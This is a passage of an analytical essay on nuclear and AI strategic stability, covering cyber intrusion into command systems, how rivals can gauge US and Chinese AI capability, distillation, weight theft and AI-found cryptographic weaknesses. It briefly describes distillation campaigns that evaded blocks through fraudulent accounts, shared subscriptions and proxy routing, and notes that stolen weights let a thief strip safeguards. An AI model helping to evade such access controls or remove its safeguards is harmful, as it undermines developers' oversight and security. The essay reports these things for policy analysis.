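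Suppose that states A and B both have nuclear weapons and are in a confrontation over a territory worth 100 points to A and 200 to B. A nuclear war would cost each of them 1,000. Neither wants war, but each can raise the risk of one, for example by putting forces on alert, and hope that the other backs down. If S is what a government gains when its rival gives way and L is what it expects to lose in a war, it should stand firm only while the risk of war, r, satisfies

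r < S / (S + L)

A should accept a risk of up to 100 / 1,100 (about 9 per cent), and B a risk of up to 200 / 1,200 (about 17 per cent). Both governments can see that B will hold out longer, so A has a good reason to settle early.

Now suppose A's hackers have found a way to block B's launch orders, and A believes B's retaliation has only a one-in-ten chance of getting through. A's expected loss falls from 1,000 to 100, and the risk it will accept rises to 100 / 200, or 50 per cent. B's leaders would settle at once if they knew this, but A cannot tell them without losing its advantage.

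B's missiles are still on display and its leaders still believe they work. They raise the pressure, expecting A to give way when the risk of nuclear war reaches 9 per cent. A knows that B will accept a risk of up to about 17 per cent, and waits for B to give way. Both are confident, and neither is bluffing. They may run a risk as high as 17 per cent over a dispute that B would have abandoned at the start if it had known the balance. If war came, it might not go as A expects, because one surviving missile could destroy a city.

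A rational B might grow suspicious when A did not back down. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that nuclear states will eventually realise that rivals may have compromised their systems, but still expect those states to underestimate the danger and rely on a deterrent weaker than they think. A's one-in-ten estimate may also be wrong, because A cannot safely check that its implant still works.

Many analysts worry more that the victim will find the intruder and strike first, a danger that Buchanan and Cunningham set out in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020). Gartzke and Lindsay think a hidden intrusion is more insidious, because a victim that discovers its weakness might decide to compromise. They set out the possible outcomes of a nuclear crisis according to whether an intrusion is real and what the target does about it:

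| | No real intrusion | Real intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Target detects nothing | Deterrence holds | War becomes more likely |
| Target detects an intrusion but cannot fix it in time | Rival can bluff, or target may strike first | Intruder can demand concessions, or target may strike first |
| Target detects an intrusion and fixes it | Suspicion and hostility grow | Suspicion and hostility grow |

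The left-hand column includes false alarms, which a rival could cause deliberately to make the target doubt its own weapons. Fixing a real intrusion restores the balance but leaves the target with evidence of hostile intent, which may make the next crisis worse.

They expect the greatest danger when a strong cyber power confronts a weak one with nuclear weapons, such as the United States and North Korea. American hackers are more likely to succeed against North Korea than against Russia, and North Korea is less likely to notice. A small arsenal is also more tempting to try to disable completely. The United States might hack North Korea's nuclear systems only to limit the damage if deterrence failed, but doing so would make deterrence more likely to fail. Allies could add to the danger, because an ally that trusted a compromised nuclear guarantee might take risks it would otherwise avoid.

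No known crisis has followed this path, and Gartzke and Lindsay describe the added risk as small. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a war game with 580 players to test whether uncertainty about technology leads to early attacks, leads to restraint, or matters less than misplaced certainty. Fear that a rival had hacked their nuclear systems did not make players rush to use nuclear weapons. Overconfidence in their own hacking was more dangerous, because it encouraged aggressive campaigns against the rival's nuclear forces. This gives some support to Gartzke and Lindsay's concern about the confident intruder, though the game does not test how two real governments would behave in a long crisis.

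Among the few respondents in the survey for the Atlantic Council who could use cyber operations and chose to escalate, Russians most often chose to attack nuclear command systems. Only 24 people chose this option, and the difference from other options was not statistically significant, but the result is a small warning that some people would consider such an attack.

How much damage an intruder could do depends on the system's design. On the podcast Horns of a Dilemma (2026), Schneider explained this using percolation theory, the mathematics of how networks break apart as they lose connections. A centralised network is efficient, but an attacker might cripple it by disabling a few hubs. Spreading control across many routes makes the network harder to disable but gives a government more systems to protect.

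Gartzke and Lindsay recommend making nuclear forces more transparent, since nuclear deterrence depends on both sides seeing the contest the same way. But a state that had penetrated its rival's command network could not reveal this as safely as the United States revealed its ability to track submarines in the 1980s.

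## Can a rival's AI capability be observed?

Secrecy makes cyber forces hard to compare, but it covers only part of an AI programme. The companies that build the leading models publish test results and sell access because they want customers. Training a model also takes data centres full of chips, which are hard to hide. Yet in 2026, close observers' estimates of the American lead over China ranged from a couple of weeks to eight months.

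### What outsiders can see

Computing power is the most visible part of a rival's AI capability. Hendrycks and Khoja point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that leading developers need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot for a government to put underground easily. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced systems, which is good evidence that no third country will overtake them soon.

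Computing power is a much weaker guide to which of the two is ahead. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates how many arithmetic operations developers used to train each model, and combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and scored 139.3. Grok 3, which the American company xAI announced a month later, took about 3.5 × 10²⁶, nearly 90 times as many, and scored 138.7. The estimates are also least reliable for the American models that a Chinese analyst would most need to assess. Epoch AI is confident of its figure for R1, but calls its figure for OpenAI's GPT-5 speculative and has none for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

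Published scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, are easier to obtain, but developers choose which scores to publish. In April, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Based on DeepSeek's reported results, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI used tests it had chosen in advance, some of which were not public, and found the model about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and the best American model scored 78 per cent.

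Chinese developers often publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can download and run it. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud computers and repeated one of DeepSeek's published results to check that it had set the model up properly. A government this open about its cyber weapons would give away its exploits. *Two Loops* (2026), a report from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), describes open development as part of China's national approach, while the leading American labs have concentrated on expensive frontier models, the most advanced of their time.

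American officials can examine Chinese models on their own machines, while Chinese officials can generally use the best American models only as customers, with the safeguards on. When British and American evaluators compared the hacking skills of Chinese and American models in July 2026, they tested the American ones with those safeguards disabled.

Even open weights show only what a company decided to release. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that it outscored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one widely used index. But *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (China Daily, 2026) reported that Moonshot had deliberately limited the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Testing the model for that ability would therefore reveal less about what Moonshot could build.

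Staff and spending are a guide to how capable a country's AI may be in a few years. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers around twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for prices, and suggests that many of the most notable innovations have come from the labs with the most computing power. Private investment is also higher in the United States, but the figures leave out the Chinese government's support for its industry.

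### What outsiders cannot see

Companies use their best models before they release them. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), an analysis by the pseudonymous writer scaling01, reports that Anthropic's staff had been able to use a version since 24 February. Fable 5, a public model with almost the same estimated ECI score, followed on 9 June. Anyone judging Anthropic by its public models was therefore about three and a half months out of date. RANE's *Moonshot's K3 Matches Capabilities of Advanced U.S. AI Models* (2026) notes that the rankings that placed Kimi K3 near the top in July left out Mythos.

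Training methods are even harder to observe, because a better algorithm needs no new building, and a finished model's weights do not reveal exactly how its developer trained it. A high score may also come partly from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a rival's stronger one. Anthropic has said several times that it traced such attempts to Chinese labs. Nobody outside the labs knows how much of China's progress distillation explains, but if it explains much, Chinese models could lose ground once American companies block it.

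Government use of AI is the least visible. Kyle Chan, who testified to a House of Representatives committee in April 2026, said that China's military and security agencies had long sought to use AI for both defence and attack. Outsiders have seen at least one case of this. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it attributed with high confidence to the Chinese state, using its coding agent to spy on about 30 organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Anthropic could see this because the spies were using its service, and it would have seen nothing if they had run an open-weight model on their own computers.

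### How far ahead is the United States?

Epoch AI's index provides the longest record. Every model at its frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap was never less than four months or more than 14. Estimates from 2026 vary more:

- In April, Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026).
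- In May, CAISI put China about eight months behind.
- In July, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent for June, down from 9 per cent in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).
- After Kimi K3 came out that month, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.
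- In September, the *New York Times* reporters Volz and Metz (2026), in *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*, said Western experts generally put the lead at around six months.
- In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state-owned newspaper, gave a gap of around 3 per cent.
- In November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models could end up nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

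These sources disagree about how the gap is changing. CAISI saw it widening, Bloomberg Intelligence saw it narrowing, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cited independent measurements in which it stayed roughly constant. The Decoder also suspected CAISI of a political agenda. That is a fair worry whenever a government judges its rival, though CAISI did choose its tests before it saw the results.

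Several groups examined Kimi K3 within days of its release on 16 July, and their reports show how much a model's apparent capability depends on the choice of test. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported its success at building web pages. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave its results on writing exploits, and Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reported the average for the leading American models.

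| Test of Kimi K3, July 2026 | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Building web pages, judged by human preference | First, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631 | The Decoder |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, mostly agent and coding tasks | 1.2 to 1.6 months behind | scaling01 |
| ECI, preliminary | 4.4 to 5.3 months behind | scaling01 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | Behind a seven-month-old American model | scaling01 |
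| ExploitBench, writing exploits for known flaws | 32 per cent, against an average of 76 | Shen |
| Full control of the target on ExploitBench | 0 of 41 tasks, against an average of 20 | UK AISI and CAISI |

Two governments could look at the same model and reach opposite conclusions if one cared about software exports and the other about cyberattacks. The hacking results are the most relevant to a military balance, but Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from a single benchmark, so its uncertainty is wide. A broader set of tests shows China less far behind. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Both of the recent models it named were Chinese.

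### Why metrics disagree

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, July 2026) explains how two sound measurements can show a gap shrinking and growing at the same time. It compares a leader whose spending on computing power grows exponentially to a follower that spends a constant amount and benefits only from better chips and algorithms. Whether the follower catches up depends on whether the metric has a ceiling.

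Suppose a task consists of independent steps and a model makes an error on each with probability ε. The model completes a task of n steps with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the longest task it can finish half the time is roughly

n ≈ 0.69 / ε

In the invented figures below, both models improve, but the leader improves faster.

| | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error per step at the start | 0.5% | 1% | |
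| Success on a ten-step task | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| Longest task finished half the time | 138 steps | 69 steps | 69 steps |
| Error per step three years later | 0.05% | 0.2% | |
| Success on a ten-step task | 99.5% | 98% | 1.5 points |
| Longest task finished half the time | 1,386 steps | 346 steps | 1,040 steps |

The follower has nearly caught up on the ten-step task, but the gap measured by length of task has grown fifteenfold. Both rows follow from the same error rates. Fogelson and colleagues prove that a metric with a ceiling always converges in the long run, while one without a ceiling converges only if it grows more slowly than log log C, where C is the amount of computing. Even when a metric converges, the gap can widen for years first.

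CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro show how a test can hide a gap between two models when both score near its maximum. DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent on one mathematics competition. On CAISI's overall scale, which has no ceiling, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek 800. That difference means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task, so DeepSeek would have about a 7 per cent chance of solving a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time.

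A ceiling on scores cannot explain why estimates of a lag in months disagree. Analysts measure the lag by finding when the leader had the follower's present score, and stretching or squeezing the scale does not change that date. Kimi K3 was one and a half months behind on one index and five on another mainly because the indices contain different tasks. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, according to scaling01, who considers the index a measure of everyday usefulness. Estimates can also differ because they measure different kinds of lag. The five-month figure means that American models were at Kimi K3's July level five months earlier. When scaling01 instead estimated how long Chinese models would take to match Mythos Preview, the trend gave 11 months from Mythos's announcement.

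The right metric depends on what a government fears. If it fears that a rival will be able to reliably turn published software flaws into exploits, the danger begins when the rival gains that ability. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that export controls on chips would delay this but not prevent it. If the government fears the speed of attacks or the number of targets a rival can hit at once, these may have no upper limit, and controls could preserve a lead. The researchers' framework leaves out contests in which only rank matters, where a tiny advantage may be worth as much as a large one. Some military contests may be like this, so two rivals with nearly equal scores could still be far from parity.

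National AI rankings have the same weakness as the cyber indices because someone has to choose the weights. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* reports that in Stanford's AI Index, China leads on volume (patents, publications, citations and robot installations), while the United States leads on influential patents, notable models and private capital. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) proposes measuring a nation's AI power by its total computing power and its number of frontier models in the newest generation, the last three generations, and all generations, much as analysts might assess an air force. The paper calls this measure notional and does not calculate it for any country. These inputs are still better than those of the cyber rankings because analysts can run many of the models they count and check what they can do, whereas the Belfer index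 had to rely largely on proxies. But a count of models would miss any that a government kept secret.

### The DeepSeek surprise

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states cannot observe each other's AI progress well enough to keep deterrence stable. He was criticising Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal in which states would sabotage any rival project that sought AI dominance, which requires them to recognise such a project in time. He was most concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain.

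Arnold's basic objection is that governments watch the wrong things. Chips, computing power and data centres are visible, but new algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient use of data may matter as much. His example is DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built with much less infrastructure than American companies were using. The company credited advances in algorithm design, among other things. The model's success shocked the stock market, and senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise, as did many American developers.

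R1 was a surprise, but it is a poor example of a hidden capability. DeepSeek had released V3, the model on which it built R1, with open weights about four weeks earlier, in late December 2024. Epoch AI's figures place R1 between OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, and o1, from that December, about four months behind the United States. Stanford's AI Index found that R1 briefly matched the best American model, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026), so here too the answer depends on the metric. Officials were surprised mostly because few of them had been paying attention. Hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before its breakthrough, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026).

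Observers were watching rivals' AI closely by July 2026, but Kimi K3 still surprised them. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model this strong until early 2027. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American leaders had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead. Fortune also called K3 a Mythos-level model, but a week later the British and American evaluators found that it could not take full control of a target in any of their 41 tests. Observers can therefore correct their mistakes quickly once a model is public, but they still predict the next one poorly.

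### False alarms and missed breakthroughs

Arnold raises three further problems:

- **Speed.** A lab could make and use a breakthrough before its rival had a clear picture of it.
- **Dispersal.** The United States has at least a dozen labs developing frontier models, many with several sites. Gul's commentary describes dozens of strong Chinese labs, which would stretch American intelligence too.
- **Espionage.** The spying that lets a state monitor a rival could also let it steal the rival's secrets, and the rival may treat it as a threat. Either side might also spread false information to look less advanced than it is.

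In Arnold's example of a false positive, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is surging ahead, but China is only preparing a national cloud computing service. American officials order sabotage, and China retaliates. In his example of a false negative, American spies miss a powerful new model architecture, and China reaches superintelligence first.

A chip stockpile alone is weak evidence of a secret sprint for superintelligence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an American analyst thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that China has begun one. A sprint would produce a visible stockpile 80 per cent of the time, and ordinary business would produce one 20 per cent of the time. Seeing a stockpile raises the analyst's estimate to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), or about 17 per cent, so about five in six such alarms would be false. A second, independent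 sign, such as top researchers ceasing to publish, might appear in 60 per cent of sprints and 10 per cent of other cases. Seeing both signs would raise the estimate to about 56 per cent.

This supports Arnold's recommendation that governments track many indicators, including algorithms, talent and energy. It also shows the limits of that approach, since 56 per cent is a weak basis for attacking a nuclear power's data centres. Arnold worries that a frightened government might do so anyway because it feared permanent domination more than retaliation. Each side would know that the other was thinking this way, adding to the pressure to strike first.

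### The reply on monitoring

Hendrycks, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal, and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict, but argue that this is true of any race for superintelligence, whether or not states adopt MAIM. Without cooperation, they say, states would still be afraid and misjudge one another.

Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that MAIM did not create the problem, but this does not help a government find out where its rival stands. Their practical claims are more useful. Intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' AI work and need little encouragement to continue. Security at most labs is lax, so a capable state can get at their secrets. Governments could add measures such as verifying the location of chips and using AI to help inspect data centres. They also think speed is less of a problem than critics fear. The critic David Abecassis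 suggested that AI systems doing all AI research by themselves could reach superintelligence in days or weeks, but Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections run from months to years, which would leave time to respond.

Arnold objected in his AI Frontiers essay that MAIM relied on verification tools that did not yet exist, and in September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja described the work on them as early but promising. Lax security at American labs supports both sides of the argument, because it makes the labs easy for Chinese intelligence to observe and equally easy to steal from, which is Arnold's point about espionage. He thinks Chinese labs are harder to penetrate because of their close ties to the state. Inspections would help most with data centres, which are already the easiest part to see, and least with algorithms. An inspector could confirm that a building held 100,000 chips and still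 not know whether the company had found a way to train a model with a tenth of them.

### More visible than cyber power, up to a point

A rival's AI capability is easier to observe than its cyber capability for two main reasons. An AI programme needs large physical inputs, which limit how many states can compete, while a skilled hacking team needs little more than an office. Commercial pressure also leads AI companies to release models that a rival can test, sometimes within days of release, but no comparable test exists for another state's exploits. An American official can therefore know much more about Chinese AI than about Chinese footholds in American networks.

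The remaining uncertainty is still large compared with the gap itself. Suppose the public gap is five months and each country may be hiding models up to three and a half months ahead of its public ones, as Anthropic was in the spring of 2026. If only the American labs are hiding something, the real lead could be as long as eight and a half months. If only the Chinese labs are, it could be as short as one and a half. This range rules out a Chinese collapse or a long American supremacy, which is more than the cyber indices can establish about Israel and Iran, but neither government can tell from it whether its rival could catch up within a season.

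Even this range assumes that hidden models are only a few months better than public ones. A new training method could make that assumption false, and a developer could use it on chips that analysts had already counted from satellite images.

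## Do AI capabilities expire or lose their value when revealed?

A cyber weapon depends on a flaw in somebody else's system, so its owner can lose it when the system's maker patches the flaw. If the owner of a trained AI model keeps a copy of its weights and has the chips to run it, the model will write code and solve mathematics problems as well in ten years as it does today, whatever rivals do. But someone else will probably have an equally good model within a few months.

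### Ability lasts, but a lead does not

Some of a model's usefulness fades. It lacks information about events after its training unless someone supplies it, and the exploits it writes lose their value over time, as human-written ones do. For example, ExploitBench, the test on which Kimi K3 did badly, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine Chrome uses to run the code in web pages. Once everyone has patched those flaws, an exploit for one of them is worthless, but a model that could write it can still write exploits for other flaws.

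A state that rents its AI from abroad can lose it much faster. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Lawfare reported that the models came back on 1 July.

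A government can expect to be the only holder of a typical zero-day for much longer than of a given level of AI ability. In the RAND data, a zero-day stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of only seven months from 2023 to 2025, and Ferren and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the United States was still ahead "only by months". Fogelson and colleagues cite research from 2024 and 2025 in which cheaper open-weight models often matched expensive proprietary ones in less than a year. But a zero-day gradually stops working once it becomes public, whereas a model still works after a rival matches it.

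Hacking ability shows how quickly this happens. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that no public model could complete a realistic simulated attack on a company from beginning to end. In 18 months, though, the best models had gone from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, and a full attempt cost about £65. In July, Kimi K3 completed a similar 32-step simulation once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models completed it six or seven times in ten. K3's developer, Moonshot, had promised to publish the model's weights by the end of that month. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a few closed models are no longer the only ones that can break into a weakly defended network without human help.

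### Why the lag has stayed short

The mathematics of Fogelson and colleagues, in which a leader's spending grows every year and a follower's does not, makes this look slightly odd. If g is the yearly growth in what a dollar of computing can do, and h is the yearly growth in the leader's spending, then after t years the follower needs this much longer to reach the level the leader has already reached:

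lag = t × (log h / log g)

Suppose g is 4, h is 2, and the two start level. After one year the leader has 8 times its original effective computing power, which the follower reaches after a year and a half. After two years the leader has 64 times, which the follower reaches after three years. The lag grows from six months to twelve and keeps growing. Doubling spending each year is a cautious assumption, since Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of the most advanced models grows between two and three and a half times a year.

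Chinese models have not fallen steadily further behind since 2023, as they would have if this were the full explanation. Chinese companies must therefore have done more than wait for cheaper computing. They have spent more and made advances of their own, and American companies and agencies say they have also copied.

A short lead can have lasting results. Suppose a government has a model that finds software flaws seven months before its rival does. It could use that time to help its own companies repair thousands of flaws, and the repairs would still be in place when the rival caught up. It could also use the model to break into the rival's networks and keep its access. The value of the lead depends on how fast the government can do these things, which an outsider would not see by comparing the two countries' models.

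### What a demonstration gives away

A state that shows its rival a model does not reveal what the rival should repair, because the model does not depend on any single flaw in the rival's systems. In the earlier formula for threats, r is the chance that a weapon still works after its owner proves it exists. This chance may be close to zero for a zero-day but is close to 1 for a model.

A rival does learn something from a display of a model's hacking ability. It can study the model's behaviour, and the National Cyber Security Centre found that the models it tested were noisy attackers and fairly easy to detect. It can also strengthen its general defences, which should help. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the AI-run attacks seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. But the rival already had good reason to fix those. Like a large cyber force,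 a model that is good at hacking is frightening in general, but a display of it proves little about the threat to any particular power grid.

Proving a capability also takes far less access to a model than copying the model does. If a rival's inspector gave a model 100 problems and it solved 70, the inspector would know its success rate on problems of that kind to within about nine percentage points.

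### Distillation

The usual way to copy a model without its weights is distillation, which requires collecting a great many of the stronger model's answers. The most valuable answers include the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it replies. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but American companies object when rivals distill their models in breach of their terms of service.

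Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily reach, but the total is 160,000 times the inspector's 100 problems. A government could therefore prove what its model can do while revealing almost nothing that would help others copy it. The loss comes from selling access to the public, which companies do because they need the money.

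In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps to protect American ones, widened the accusation in a joint advisory with CISA and the FBI (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the original three, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. They described companies that shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, sent requests through grey-market proxies called "transfer stations", and switched automatically to another route when an American company blocked one. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said it made development significantly faster and cheaper.

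That month Anthropic also published a new count, which ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports, citing The Hacker News. A campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges, more than nine times the February total for three companies. Some labs bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and some quietly passed their own customers' requests to it. The rise may partly reflect better detection.

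None of these accusers is neutral. Anthropic sells the product that it says others are copying, and the agencies work for a government that wants to stay ahead of China. The number of exchanges also does not show how much the copying helped. The agencies say that DeepSeek used distillation to train both R1 and V3, which could be true alongside DeepSeek's own account of better algorithms. If R1 did owe part of its skill to American products, the surprise it caused is weaker evidence that a rival can leap forward unseen.

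Distillation presumably helps a follower get close to the leader more than it helps the follower overtake it, because the follower learns from answers the leader's model can already give. The leader can slow this down by keeping its best model to itself, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but then it has less to sell.

### Methods and weights

A rival can also save money by learning that a method works, because much research spending goes on ideas that fail. Suppose a lab has ten plausible training methods, only one of which works, and each costs $50 million to try. Trying them in random order will cost $275 million on average. If a competitor's paper, a departing employee or a hint in a product reveals which method succeeded, the cost falls to $50 million. Even an announcement that doesn't name the method makes it easier to persuade managers to keep searching.

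It is hard to measure how much value a capability loses when it is revealed. DeepSeek released R1 only about four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models. Nobody outside DeepSeek can say how much of that speed came from knowing that the approach worked, how much from distillation, and how much from its own research.

Theft of a model's weights would be the most complete loss. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each would take up a few terabytes and fit on a pocket-sized drive. A thief who took the weights of an unreleased American model would get all its capabilities and could remove its safeguards. The thief would still need many chips to use the model widely. The owner's copy would work as before, so the owner would lose only its lead.

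There is much less public evidence of such thefts than of distillation. The concern rests mostly on the opportunity for theft, since security at most labs is lax, according to Hendrycks and Khoja. VandeHei (2026) notes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the American labs are responsible for their own security and police themselves.

### Discoveries made with AI

Some of what a model produces can expire or lose its value when revealed, as a cyber weapon can. Woodward and Rogoyski report Anthropic's finding that a preview of its most advanced model had, on its own, found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. Each of these is an ordinary zero-day, with a limited life and the risk that disclosure will lead to a patch. The model can still find others after any one of them is patched.

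The most important example so far concerns cryptography. When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key over a network that anyone can tap. The security depends on a mathematical operation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the two main systems in use, multiplying two huge prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is hard. The other system relies on a problem about points on elliptic curves.

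On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always been there. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which the US government adopted to withstand future quantum computers. The companies had told the government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries.

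A weakness in this sense means a faster attack, which may still be far too slow to use. Breaking a common type of elliptic curve that uses 256-bit numbers should take around 2¹²⁸ steps. An attack that needed only 2¹⁰⁰ would be about 270 million times faster, and cryptographers would call the curve broken. But 2¹⁰⁰ steps is still some 3,600 times the number of arithmetic operations that Epoch AI estimates for training Grok 3, and each step would take many operations. VandeHei reports that at least three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google, have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. Anyone who stole such a discovery would also need the computing power to use it.

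### Secret, slow to repair and hard to warn about

The government had known for months. VandeHei dates the labs' private conversations with the Trump administration to the summer. On 2 December the NSA and two other government offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The offices named no algorithms and did not consider the discoveries an immediate and widespread threat.

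Outsiders began guessing at the secret within two days, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected their guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely respected cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms that the NSA's guidance flagged that the secret was probably an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needed no quantum computer. The security specialist Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that P-256, a very common curve of this type, was broken. The head of the internet company Cloudflare, which the government had briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. These guesses may be wrong, but a foreign intelligence service could read them too, and would have a better idea of where to look than it had in November.

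A state therefore gives up some advantage when it issues a warning, even one that leaves out every detail. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) describe the government's difficulty as how to warn people without causing panic or helping adversaries. Keeping quiet would also have been dangerous, because American banks and agencies use the same cryptography as everyone else. A state can sometimes quietly protect its own networks against an ordinary exploit and leave a rival's exposed, but it cannot replace a whole country's encryption without the rest of the world noticing.

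Replacing common encryption is slow. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order had already brought federal agencies' deadline forward from 2035 to 2030, and that Google has set its own for 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems by the middle of 2027. The NSA also told organisations to identify equipment that can't be updated. A weakness in common encryption might therefore stay useful for years after its discovery becomes known, compared with weeks for a browser flaw.

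An ability to break current encryption would keep some of its value even after everyone had moved to new encryption. *NSA Urges Immediate Move to Post-Quantum Encryption After AI Cryptography Warnings* (Faisal, 2026) reports the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. If a foreign intelligence service recorded an embassy's messages in 2026, the embassy's switch to new encryption in 2028 would not protect those messages. Patching a software flaw leaves attackers no comparable stock of material to exploit.

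Both companies will publish a result when it has no such use. On 30 November Anthropic released an AI-made attack on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers judged it impractical, and Anthropic said only that it had become somewhat less confident in that mathematics over the long run. The findings it kept back are presumably closer to working.

### The request to pause

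The NSA also tried to limit the research itself. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the *New York Times* reported that the agency had asked the two companies to stop their work on cryptography and leave any more to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. Two anonymous sources in a Reuters story, published in The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused, Anthropic since October and Google since November. They added that the NSA was considering security clearances for such research and a right to see significant findings first. The joint statement announced no pause, and VandeHei thought it unclear whether every company had complied. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say that the government was right to make these decisions.

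VandeHei reports that one of the officials' fears was that China could steal the work. A pause makes sense against theft, because nobody can steal a result that doesn't exist, but it does much less against a rival that makes the discovery itself. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She wants companies to disclose dangerous results carefully and continue the research. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

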